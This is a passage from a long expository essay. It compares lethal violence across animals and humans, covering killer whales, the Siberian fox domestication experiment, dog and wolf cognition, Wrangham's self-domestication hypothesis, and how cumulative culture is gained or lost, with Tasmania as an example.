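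Opportunity may be part of the reason. Wilson and colleagues note that bonobos and western chimpanzees can spend more time in company, which leaves fewer isolated animals to attack. Bryon and colleagues describe theories in which more plentiful food in bonobo forests let females stay together, form alliances and restrain aggressive males. Bonobos may therefore differ from chimpanzees in opportunity as well as disposition, and neither explanation requires a difference in intelligence.

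### Are more intelligent mammals more violent?

Two species are too few to show whether intelligence and killing are related in general. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. They counted everything from fights between groups to the killing of infants. Almost 40% of the species had at least some such deaths, but the average share was only 0.3%.

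Closely related species tended to have similar rates. The researchers used this pattern to predict the human rate from our place in the mammal family tree, and got 2%, or one death in 50. Meerkats, which are not known for great intelligence, had one of the highest rates, so the high rates among primates in general may not be due to their intelligence. According to Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?*, other meerkats cause about 20% of meerkat deaths, often when a dominant female kills a subordinate's pups.

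Gómez and colleagues found more killing within species that both live in groups and defend a territory. An animal that lives alone has few chances to kill its own kind, and a territory gives neighbours something to fight over. The study did not test brain size or intelligence.

Killing an infant requires much less strength and coordination than killing an adult, so the two are worth studying separately. In *Killing conspecific adults in mammals*, Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías (2021) found records of more than 350 mammal species killing adults of their own kind. They compared four motives: mating, defending resources, protecting offspring and eating the victim. Killing by males was more common where males were larger than females and had evolved weapons for fighting rivals, traits that give an animal the means to kill. Killing by females was associated with infanticide, which suggests that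 females mostly kill to defend their young.

*Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared aggression and killing in 100 species of wild primate, including humans. About 65% of the species had been seen to kill infants, 22% to kill adults of other groups and 19% to kill adults of their own group. Species with one kind of killing were more likely to have the others, with correlations of about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Milder aggression, such as chasing and threatening, had no clear relationship with any kind of killing. This is consistent with bonobos, which fight often but hardly ever kill.

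Majolo and colleagues accounted for group size, diet, territoriality, sex ratio and the size difference between males and females, but not brain size. They recorded only whether a species had ever killed, so a monkey species with one confirmed killing counts the same as chimpanzees, which have dozens. Species that scientists have watched for only a few years may look more peaceful than they are.

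Cowl and Shultz, in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, tested whether brain size was related to quarrels rather than killings, using data on females in 23 primate species. Females in larger-brained species had more conflicts with each other in total, but the number of conflicts between any two females did not depend on brain size and was lower in larger groups. A likely reason for the higher total is that large-brained primates tend to live in large groups, where each female has more rivals. Even if large brains do cause more quarrels, Majolo and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that this leads to more killing. These studies neither show nor rule out that more intelligent mammals kill more.

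### Killer whales

Killer whales are the largest dolphins. A big male can be eight metres long and weigh more than six tonnes, and no other animal preys on adults. They live in family groups led by older females and hunt together, using methods that differ between populations. In Antarctica, several whales swim side by side towards an ice floe and raise a wave that washes a seal into the water. On some beaches in Argentina and the Crozet Islands, killer whales slide ashore to seize young seals, then wriggle back into the sea. A whale that does this badly can get stranded and die, so the young practise for years alongside adults, who sometimes push them up the beach. Off south-western Australia, groups of killer whales have killed adult blue whales, which are many times their weight.

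With such abilities, killer whales could eat almost anything in the sea, but many populations are very selective. Two kinds share the coastal waters of British Columbia and Washington State. One eats fish, mainly salmon, and the other eats seals, porpoises and other marine mammals, which the fish-eaters usually leave alone. In 1970, captors near Vancouver Island tried to feed fish to some of the mammal-eaters. Three of them refused it for about 75 days, and one died before the other two began to eat. The two populations have been genetically separate for a very long time, so the difference in diet may not be entirely learned, but it is not due to strength or, as far as anyone knows, intelligence.

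Killer whales seem to kill one another much less often than chimpanzees do. Gómez and colleagues (2016) found that lethal violence within species was uncommon among whales generally. In 2016, however, researchers off Vancouver Island saw an adult male killer whale and his mother attack an unrelated female and kill her newborn calf, the first confirmed infanticide in the species. Whales spend most of their lives underwater, so there may be other killings that nobody has seen.

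### Killer whales and people

The best-documented case of a wild killer whale biting a person was in 1972, when a surfer in California needed about 100 stitches. The whale let go, and may have mistaken him for a seal or sea lion. No wild killer whale is confirmed to have killed a person, partly because few people swim in the cold waters where killer whales are most common. But low exposure does not seem to be the whole reason, since kayakers and surfers meet them and tourists in Norway pay to snorkel near them. The simplest explanation is that people are not among the animals that killer whales learn to hunt. Chimpanzees are far smaller, yet wild ones have killed several young children near villages in East Africa.

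Captive killer whales have been involved in four human deaths, in 1991, 1999, 2009 and 2010. Only a few dozen live in marine parks at any one time, so their record is much worse than that of the tens of thousands in the wild. Captive whales are near trainers every day, which gives them more opportunities to attack. They also live in small pools, often with unrelated animals they cannot get away from, and many critics believe this makes them aggressive. Four deaths are too few to separate these explanations, especially as one male, Tilikum, was involved in three of them. His temperament or history may have mattered as much as the conditions all captive whales share. The deaths do show that killer whales can easily kill people, so inability does not explain their record in the wild.

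Since 2020, killer whales off Spain and Portugal have been ramming boats, mostly sailing yachts. They push and bite the rudder, often until it breaks, and then tend to lose interest. They have damaged hundreds of boats and sunk several, but in the first five years no one was reported killed. The whales come from a small population that feeds on bluefin tuna, and only some of its members take part.

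A popular theory is that a female whom researchers call White Gladis was the first to damage boats, in revenge after one injured her. There is no direct evidence of the injury or the motive. Many whale specialists think the whales are playing, partly because young animals are often involved and the whales have left the crews of sinking boats alone. Killer whales also pick up pointless habits from one another. In 1987, whales in the north-eastern Pacific began carrying dead salmon on their heads, and the fad spread to other groups before dying out the next year. Even if the whales damaging boats are playing and not hostile, they could drown someone by breaking a yacht's steering in bad weather.

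The boat-ramming also shows that a long peaceful record can quickly become out of date, because intelligent animals can learn new targets as well as new methods. Earlier generations of these whales could also have broken rudders, but there is no record of them making a habit of it. Once a few whales had started, others could copy them within months, whereas a genetic change would have taken generations to spread.

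### What intelligence adds to an attack

Majolo and colleagues name cooperation and planning as two mental skills that help an animal kill adults of its own species. Planning includes choosing where to attack and how many attackers to bring. Chimpanzees on patrol appear to use both skills, but Majolo and colleagues suspect that in most other primates such killings depend more on chance, as when a group comes across a lone stranger.

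Animals with much simpler minds can do some of this. Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) note in *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences* that conflict between groups occurs in animals from primates to ants, and ant colonies fight battles in which thousands die. Lions also take numbers into account. When researchers in Tanzania played recorded roars, lionesses were more likely to approach if they outnumbered the lions on the recording. So chimpanzees do not need exceptional intelligence to attack together or to avoid evenly matched fights, though recognising individual voices and keeping a patrol silent probably make their attacks safer for them.

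Intelligence seems to help killer whales more than it helps chimpanzees, because washing a seal off the ice takes precise teamwork and hunting on a beach takes years of learning. It lets killer whales catch prey they could not catch by strength alone. But the next victim is easier to predict from which chimpanzees a party treats as its own group, or from what a killer whale's mother taught it to eat, than from how intelligent either animal is.

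## Dogs, foxes and humans: what domestication changes

Unlike with chimpanzees and killer whales, people have partly chosen whom domestic animals attack, by deciding which animals could breed. Domestication is genetic change in a population that people breed or that lives alongside them, typically towards tameness, which means letting people come close without fleeing or attacking. It has produced pairs of close relatives, such as dogs and wolves, that have similar bodies but behave very differently towards humans. Some researchers think that our own species also became calmer as it evolved, because groups killed their most violent members.

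### The Siberian foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev noticed that many domestic animals share traits such as white patches, floppy ears and curly tails, although farmers had bred them for different purposes. He suspected that these traits were by-products of breeding for tameness. In 1959 he began to test the idea in Siberia on silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers raise for fur. Trut (1999), who helped carry out the experiment, describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication*.

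Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes. Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the researchers put each pup in one of three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation the researchers needed to add another class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that sought people out and licked them as dogs do. In later years they let only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come from breeding and not from experience.

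They also swapped newborn pups between mothers and moved embryos from tame females to aggressive ones and the reverse. From this work they estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a short equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

S is the difference between the average score of the chosen parents and that of the whole population, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and R is the rise in the next generation's average. If the chosen foxes scored ten points above average and passed on the full 35%, their pups would average 3.5 points more than the previous generation. Ten equally strict rounds would add 35 points. Selection can therefore produce animals tamer than any of the founders without new mutations.

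Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the share at 18% for the tenth generation, 35% for the twentieth and 70 to 80% by 1999. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, but the tame ones did not until nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. Tame foxes could still be aggressive toward one another, and Trut describes pups snarling fiercely at each other as they competed for a person's attention.

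The team also bred a separate line of foxes for aggression towards people, and selected neither line for intelligence. Foxes from the two lines have the same teeth and live in similar cages, but a tame fox licks a person's hand, while an aggressive one would bite it.

### Were the founding foxes wild?

Belyaev's foxes came from farmed stock, although popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into pets within ten generations. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a fur trade promoter, holding a farmed fox in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. DNA inherited through the mother, from all 24 foxes sampled in the experiment, matched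 that of Canadian foxes.

Trut had already written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. Belyaev also picked animals that were calm even for farm foxes. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* describes the 130 founders as the foxes that avoided people least.

The main result holds despite this history, since the foxes did become much tamer and the embryo transfers point to a genetic cause. But the history does help explain why they changed so quickly. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, also concludes that selection probably worked on variants the founders already carried. Starting with wild animals is harder. Trut's group tried to domesticate 50 wild-caught river otters, but only eight contributed to the next generation, and the group eventually gave up. In response,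 *The domestication of the larynx* notes that the experiment also worked with wild-caught rats, but Lord and colleagues point out that those rats had been living close to humans.

The by-products of breeding foxes for tameness are less certain than the tameness itself. Lord and colleagues compared how often several traits appeared in the tame foxes and in farm foxes not bred for tameness.

| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes | Present on the Canadian farms? |
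|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Some foxes had white patches or floppy ears before the experiment, so breeding for tameness did not create these traits. It might still have made white patches more common, but so might chance, which can cause large changes in a small breeding population. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamest foxes within the tame line were the most likely to have patches. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replied that Lord and colleagues' criteria were too strict and excluded traits that nearly all domestic animals share.

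One theory links tameness to an animal's looks through neural crest cells, which in the embryo give rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and the part of the adrenal glands that makes adrenaline. An animal with fewer of these cells might be calmer and have white patches. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that a dog's colouring did not predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes the physical changes to the disruption of normal breeding under domestication, for example because males no longer fight over mates. If this is right, a white patch or a short face is poor evidence that an animal's ancestors became tamer.

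### Dogs and wolves raised alike

Most dogs grow up with people and most wolves do not, so comparing a family pet with a wild wolf would mix the effects of breeding and upbringing. At the Wolf Science Center in Austria, staff raise dogs and wolves by hand and keep them in packs under the same conditions. The table lists tests done there.

| Test | Animals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food from the noise a container made when shaken | 12 wolves, 14 pack dogs, 12 pet dogs | Wolves did better |
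| Finding food from a person's signals | The same animals | No clear difference |
| Two animals pulling both ends of a rope at once | 7 pairs of wolves, 8 pairs of dogs | Wolves succeeded in 100 of 416 attempts, dogs in 2 of 472 |
| Pulling the rope with a familiar person | 15 wolves, 12 dogs | Both did equally well |

The noise test requires causal reasoning, because the animal must infer that something inside the container is making the sound. The rope test requires cooperation, because the rope slips out if only one animal pulls. Dogs probably failed it partly because they avoid crowding each other near food, which prevents fights but also teamwork. With a human partner, the dogs cooperated as well as the wolves, but the wolves more often took the lead while the dogs waited for the person to move.

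Dog puppies have an advantage over wolf puppies in dealing with people. A team at Duke University compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, all aged between 5 and 18 weeks. The wolves had far more human contact, including people sleeping beside them, while the dogs still lived mainly with their mothers and littermates. When a person pointed to hidden food, 17 of 31 dog puppies chose correctly more often than chance, but none of 26 wolf puppies did. The dogs were also 30 times as likely as the wolves to approach a stranger. The two groups did about equally well in tests of memory and self-control.

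Older wolves can learn to use human signals. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that wolves, dolphins and seals can do so after long and intensive contact with people, and concludes that an animal does not need domesticated ancestors to have the skill. Fox pups from the tame Siberian line also followed pointing about as well as dog puppies did, although nobody had bred them for this skill. The simplest explanation is that animals pay more attention to people when they are not afraid of them.

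Attention to people can also make an animal look less intelligent than it is. In another experiment, ten wolves and 20 dogs got two minutes to open a puzzle box with food inside. The wolves succeeded about 80% of the time and the dogs about 5%. Many of the dogs soon stopped trying and looked at the person nearby. A dog that gives up may be waiting for help rather than baffled by the box. The animals had also grown up under different conditions, which may also have affected the results.

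No single ranking of wolves and dogs fits these results, though the samples are small and several of the tests come from one centre with a few packs of related animals. Wolves did better on tests with noises and ropes, dog puppies did better on tests with pointing, and the two did about equally well on several others. The more consistent difference is that dogs approach people, watch them and wait for them. Friendliness has not made dogs harmless, because they live so close to people that their bites cause most human rabies cases.

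### Do domestic animals have smaller brains?

Researchers have long reported that domestic animals have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives, and some have concluded that domestication made them less intelligent. This comparison can mislead because farmers often breed animals to be heavier. Suppose a wild rabbit weighs 2 kg and has a 10 g brain, 0.5% of its weight. A domestic rabbit that weighs 8 kg and has a 12 g brain would have a larger brain but a ratio of only 0.15%. Lord and colleagues found a real study with this problem, in which the domestic rabbits were four times as heavy as the wild ones.

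Finding the right wild animal for the comparison is also hard. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, list several doubtful choices. Researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from an early domestic population. They compared alpacas with guanacos, though alpacas descend from vicuñas. The wolves that gave rise to dogs are extinct, and dogs of average size show no significant difference from modern wolves in one brain measurement. Pigs had looked like the best case for a real reduction in brain size, but people domesticated two distinct kinds of wild boar in different places, and domestic and wild pigs have interbred ever since.

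Breeding experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers know the animals' ancestry, but their results conflict. *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021) reports brain measurements from 30 male foxes from the Siberian project. The tame foxes' brains were no smaller than those of ordinary farm foxes, and both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells. In *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size*, by contrast, researchers bred red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for low fear of humans. The birds' brains and bodies changed in ways that resembled the differences between wild junglefowl and domestic chickens.

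Even a real reduction in brain size would not show that an animal had become less intelligent overall. *Volumes of brain structures in captive wild-type and laboratory rats* found that laboratory rats have smaller brains relative to body weight than wild-type rats, with especially clear reductions in areas that process sights and sounds or control movement. A caged rat with no predators has less need of sharp senses, and it could lose some of that sharpness without becoming worse at solving problems.

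### Why large animals seldom kill their handlers

A horse weighs about half a tonne and can kill a person with one kick. Cattle are often heavier, and a male Asian elephant can weigh five tonnes. People live and work beside these animals every day, and people's safety depends on the animals' disposition and on the precautions people take.

Breeding matters most for horses and cattle. For thousands of years, farmers have killed, sold or castrated animals that attacked them, and bred from calmer ones. Castration also lowers testosterone, so a steer or a gelding is usually easier to handle than a bull or a stallion. Even so, cattle killed 21 people between 2003 and 2008 in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, which together had about 20 million cattle. Bulls killed ten of the 21, although they are a small minority of the animals. In 16 cases the animal seems to have struck the victim on purpose.

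Working elephants are usually tame but not domesticated. Taming changes an animal during its life but doesn't change what its offspring inherit, as domestication does. People have traditionally caught many of them in the wild. In Myanmar's timber camps, elephants spend their nights loose in the forest, where many of the females mate with wild bulls. Handlers therefore have to tame each calf from the beginning, usually at about four or five years old, and the methods can be brutal. A foal also needs training, but it has inherited a milder temperament from many generations of selectively bred ancestors.

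The difference shows when training fails. Male elephants go through periods called musth, when their testosterone rises steeply and they become much more aggressive. A bull that has obeyed the same handler for years may kill him during musth. Experienced handlers watch for signs such as a dark fluid running down the side of the head, and chain the animal until musth passes, but elephants still kill handlers often enough to make the work dangerous.

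Training makes obedience a habit. A horse learns that turning stops the pressure of the rein, and an elephant learns to connect a word or a touch behind the ear with food or pain. Domestic animals also depend on people, who control their food, water and gates. A cow that killed the farmer would still be fenced in, with nobody to fill its trough in winter.

People also know things that the animals cannot find out. A farmer knows which bull injured a neighbour, how a latch works, what a sedative does and when the lorry to the slaughterhouse is coming. Cattle walk up the slaughterhouse ramp because they don't know what is at the top. A horse may learn that one rider falls off easily, but it cannot tell other horses or plan an escape with them. Human intelligence contributes a great deal to this advantage, but most handlers learned to use the bridle and the fence from other people rather than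 inventing them.

### Two kinds of aggression

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham defines domestication by a reduction in reactive aggression alone. Reactive aggression is violence in immediate response to a threat or provocation, such as a punch in a quarrel. Proactive aggression is planned violence towards a chosen goal or victim, such as an ambush. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) argues that humans have little reactive aggression for an ape but are exceptionally good at proactive aggression. It cites a comparison in which fights between two individuals were 100 to 1,000 times less frequent among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos.

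According to the self-domestication hypothesis, a species can evolve lower reactive aggression without another species breeding it for tameness. Wrangham's best animal example is the bonobo. Compared with chimpanzees, bonobos have less aggressive males, shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains. If alliances of females held back the most aggressive males, those males would have fathered fewer young.

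Wrangham proposes a more violent cause in humans, building on the execution hypothesis of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In most group-living primates the strongest male bullies the rest, taking food and mates. According to Boehm, weaker men in human groups began to band together and kill such bullies. Men with quick tempers then left fewer descendants. A coalition that could kill the strongest man could kill anyone, so it also became dangerous to be selfish, break the rules or simply have a bad reputation. Over thousands of generations, this could have made people calmer and more eager to fit in.

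Chimpanzees also kill members of their own community, but their alpha males are still bullies. Wrangham explains this with records of 13 gang attacks by chimpanzees on males in their own group, seven of them fatal. The alpha male was an attacker in six and the victim in only three. Most of the attacks seem to have been unplanned and to have grown out of a quarrel or a contest for rank. In the best-observed killing, an alpha male called Pimu bit a rival while the two were grooming, and they fought. Four other males then arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours. He died, and the male who had led the attack replaced him as alpha.

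Chimpanzees on a raid do not have to discuss whom to attack, because any stranger is a target. When the victim belongs to their own community, each attacker needs to know that the others are on his side and not the victim's. Wrangham thinks that only humans have the language to settle this in advance. In hunter-gatherer societies, the group typically agrees that a man has to die and chooses someone to ambush him, often one of his relatives, which helps to prevent a feud. The victim's strength hardly matters if he is alone or asleep.

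### How calmer people could become better killers

In Wrangham's account, a species can lose much of its reactive aggression while getting better at organised killing, through changes that strengthen one another. People who rarely lose their tempers can sit together and talk, which lets them agree on a victim and a plan. A good plan makes killing safer for the killers, so they can do it more often. The killings remove hot-tempered people and those who refuse to go along with the group. The survivors' descendants are calmer and more willing to conform, which makes them easier to recruit for the next killing.

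The argument can also apply to victims who weren't bullies. Wrangham mentions people killed as troublemakers or because others thought they brought bad luck. The argument can extend to enemies outside the group too, though his paper is mainly about killing within it. An army has to keep thousands of armed men crowded together for months without their attacking one another, so men who responded to every insult with violence would make poor soldiers, however fiercely they fought.

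Disposition therefore should not be treated as a single scale from gentle to violent. In the formula from the first section, lower reactive aggression reduces d, the share of encounters in which someone does harm, while planning and cooperation can increase s, the damage done each time. A calm population might have few fights and still kill a great many people in a single campaign. The absence of brawls is thus weak evidence about what people would do together, though this does not imply that calm people are secretly violent.

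### Objections to the human story

Nobody knows how often people executed one another 300,000 years ago, when Wrangham thinks the process began. He acknowledges that no one seems to have worked out mathematically when weaker men would benefit from killing an alpha. Injuries on old skulls are also inconclusive. One study found head injuries in about 5% of both Neanderthals and early modern humans in Eurasia, although the modern humans should have been calmer if Wrangham is right. Some of those injuries may have come from hunting, and the thinner skulls of modern humans may break more easily.

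Another difficulty is that Wrangham's account requires humans to have had language good enough for plotting before they became calmer. Other researchers think language could develop only once people were calm enough to spend time talking. Wrangham concedes that nobody has explained why our ancestors would have acquired better language than the Neanderthals, who show no physical signs of self-domestication. He doubts that weapons explain why killing a bully became safe, because people already had good spears 400,000 years ago and arrows appeared only 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, and neither date matches when humans became calmer.

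Much of the case for human self-domestication comes from anatomy. We have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter skeletons than earlier humans, and many domestic animals differ from their wild ancestors in the same ways. If tameness does not cause such traits in foxes and dogs, the traits are weak evidence of how aggressive our ancestors were. Faces and teeth might have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer food. Wrangham also cites differences between humans and Neanderthals in genes that affect neural crest cells. These differences show that something about the cells changed, but not that executions caused the change.

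If selection against aggression reduces pigment as a by-product, less violent species should have paler tissue around the iris, as humans do. Perea-García, Massen and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in other primates in *Photoregulatory functions drive variation in eye coloration across macaque species*. They measured eye colour in 1,121 photographs of macaques and baboons and compared it with how often each species kills its own kind. The share of deaths due to such killing had no detectable effect on eye colour. In a second test, species known to kill adults had slightly paler eye tissue than the others, the opposite of the prediction.

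This is evidence against the proposed link between pigment and aggression, but it is much weaker evidence about whether humans killed their bullies. Killing is also an imperfect measure of reactive aggression, since it includes infanticide and planned attacks. By Wrangham's reasoning, a species could be calm in everyday life and still kill regularly.

Humans might instead have become calmer without executions, because groups shunned bullies or women preferred gentler men. Wrangham replies that a strong man could take what others refused him unless they were prepared to kill him, and that nobody has shown that shunning works without that threat. *Human Social Evolution* rejects the comparison with domestic animals altogether. It argues that humans evolved more control over their emotions, partly through language and upbringing, rather than simply becoming tamer. On that view, a person may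 feel as much anger as a chimpanzee but be better at holding it back, so the mental abilities that help people plan a killing would also help them avoid a fight.

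## Early humans: accumulated knowledge and the loss of large animals

The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. These people had brains about as large as ours, but the rounded shape of modern brains became normal only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and cities and smelted metal came thousands of years later. So people with brains about as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of our species' existence, and they continued to do so for more than 20,000 years after the modern brain shape became normal.

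Hunter-gatherers had to know which plants were poisonous, when each one ripened and how to prepare it. It is therefore unfair to ask why such a smart and curious species needed over 100,000 years to figure out how plants work, as a commenter does in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of whether AI could dominate people as people dominate chimpanzees. Farming would also have been difficult in the cold, dry and unstable climate of the last ice age, and people in several parts of the world took it up separately within a few thousand years after the ice age ended.

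Climate cannot explain why people then needed another 10,000 years or so to develop steam engines and antibiotics. A child born 30,000 years ago and brought up today would presumably learn to read and drive like anyone else. That child's parents lacked cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

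### Stranded explorers

In April 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned to their depot at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior after walking to the north coast. The men they had left there had set off for home that morning. The three soon ran short of food, although the Yandruwandha people had no trouble feeding themselves in the same area.

The Yandruwandha gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases people grind into flour. The explorers began to gather and grind nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker even though they ate a lot of it. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's way of washing and heating it seems to have removed most of the danger. Burke and Wills died that winter. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who kept him alive until a rescue party came in September.

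The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success*, along with the story of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition. Franklin's two ships got stuck in the ice near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died. Inuit families lived in the same region by hunting seals at their breathing holes and wearing caribou skins. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the Inuit how to dress and how to drive dogs.

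Burke and Wills are the better example of why inherited knowledge matters, because the three men at Cooper Creek had enough food around them but did not know how to prepare it. The more than 100 hungry sailors might have starved even if they had hunted as well as the Inuit, since the land could feed people only in small bands. The Yandruwandha could prepare nardoo safely without understanding vitamins. They prepared it as their parents had, and over many generations people had dropped the methods that made them ill.

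### Learning alone and learning from others

If humans depend this much on other people's knowledge, they should be unusually good at acquiring it. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two amounts. Six were about other minds, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

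| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues tested children who were too young for school because the study was about the skills humans start with. They argue that children's early skill at learning from others helps them acquire everything else, including adult skill with numbers and tools. If brains three times as large had made humans better at everything, the children should have led in both kinds of task.

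Children and chimpanzees scored equally on the physical tasks overall, but children did better when they had to judge a hidden cause before touching anything, for example by working out from a noise which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The apes, unlike the children, also had to learn from a member of another species. The researchers say that earlier studies with the same social tasks showed no clear effect of whether the demonstrator was a human or an ape.

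Cumulative culture requires learners to build on the solutions they copy. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues built a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

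Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey did in 53 hours. Fifteen of 35 children aged three and four reached it in two and a half hours. The children also behaved differently. They told each other which button to push, copied one another and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food away. Every child who reached the third stage had been taught, had mostly copied others or had received a gift.

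Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity explained the children's success, but they had not tested any children alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children of similar age, one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine reached the third stage without help, compared with 15 in the groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer at the first stage, which 27 children in the groups solved, compared with 16 of those tested alone. Other children may have helped mainly by making the box seem worth trying.

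Reindl and colleagues point out that researchers use the term "cumulative culture" in two ways. Some apply it to any skill that improves as it passes from one individual to the next. Others reserve it for skills that no individual could invent from scratch, such as making a bow and arrow. The box did not require cumulative culture in this stricter sense, because some children could solve it alone. Animals may well have cumulative culture in the looser sense. The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, thought that cumulative culture in other species must be extremely rare if it exists, but that Dean's data did not prove its absence in chimpanzees.

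### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that copy what they could not invent

In 2024, two teams reported that animals can learn skills they fail to invent. For *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, with 66 animals between them. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, drop the ball in and let the drawer close. About 75 balls lay nearby. In three months no chimpanzee worked this out, though each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts.

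The researchers trained one female from each group in private, then let the others watch her. Fourteen chimpanzees learned the trick, each after seeing it at least nine times, and those who had watched more learned faster. But most did not learn it, including one who had seen it 406 times. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cannot tell whether the successful ones copied the actions or only noticed that balls and drawers mattered and worked out the rest.

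Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box with sugar solution under a lid. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, which gave no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid. Bees in three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours without a demonstrator, and none opened one. Of 15 bees paired with a trained demonstrator, five learned to open the box within 13 hours, though only two of them opened ten or more boxes.

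Bumblebees have very small brains, so it may not take much intelligence for an animal to copy a skill it could not invent. But in both experiments the skill came from people. Even the demonstrator bees needed about two days of training, with a temporary reward under the blue tab. Nobody has shown that chimpanzees or bumblebees would invent the next step, pass it on and repeat the process many times. Humans do this so routinely that few people own anything they could make alone from raw materials.

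### What Tasmania lost

Knowledge can also decline when too few people share it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, uses Tasmania as an example. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the Tasmanians then had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived.

By then Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest set recorded for any people of the time. Mainland Aboriginal people 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanians hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. In the cold they wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased the rest of their bodies, whereas people in southern Australia had warm possum-skin cloaks.

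At least some of this was loss. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. People elsewhere used such tools to make clothing, so the loss of bone tools and the loss of clothing may be connected.

Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors wrote that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Some archaeologists think the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that fishing would then be a skill they never developed instead of one they lost. Their not fishing would still be odd on an island where Europeans caught enormous amounts of fish.

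### How a population gains or loses a skill

Henrich assumes that Tasmanians were as intelligent as other people and looks for the cause in their population size. In his model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person among them. Their copies are usually worse than the original, by a typical amount α, the copying loss. The copies also vary by an amount β, because learners make different mistakes and occasionally improve on the original by accident.

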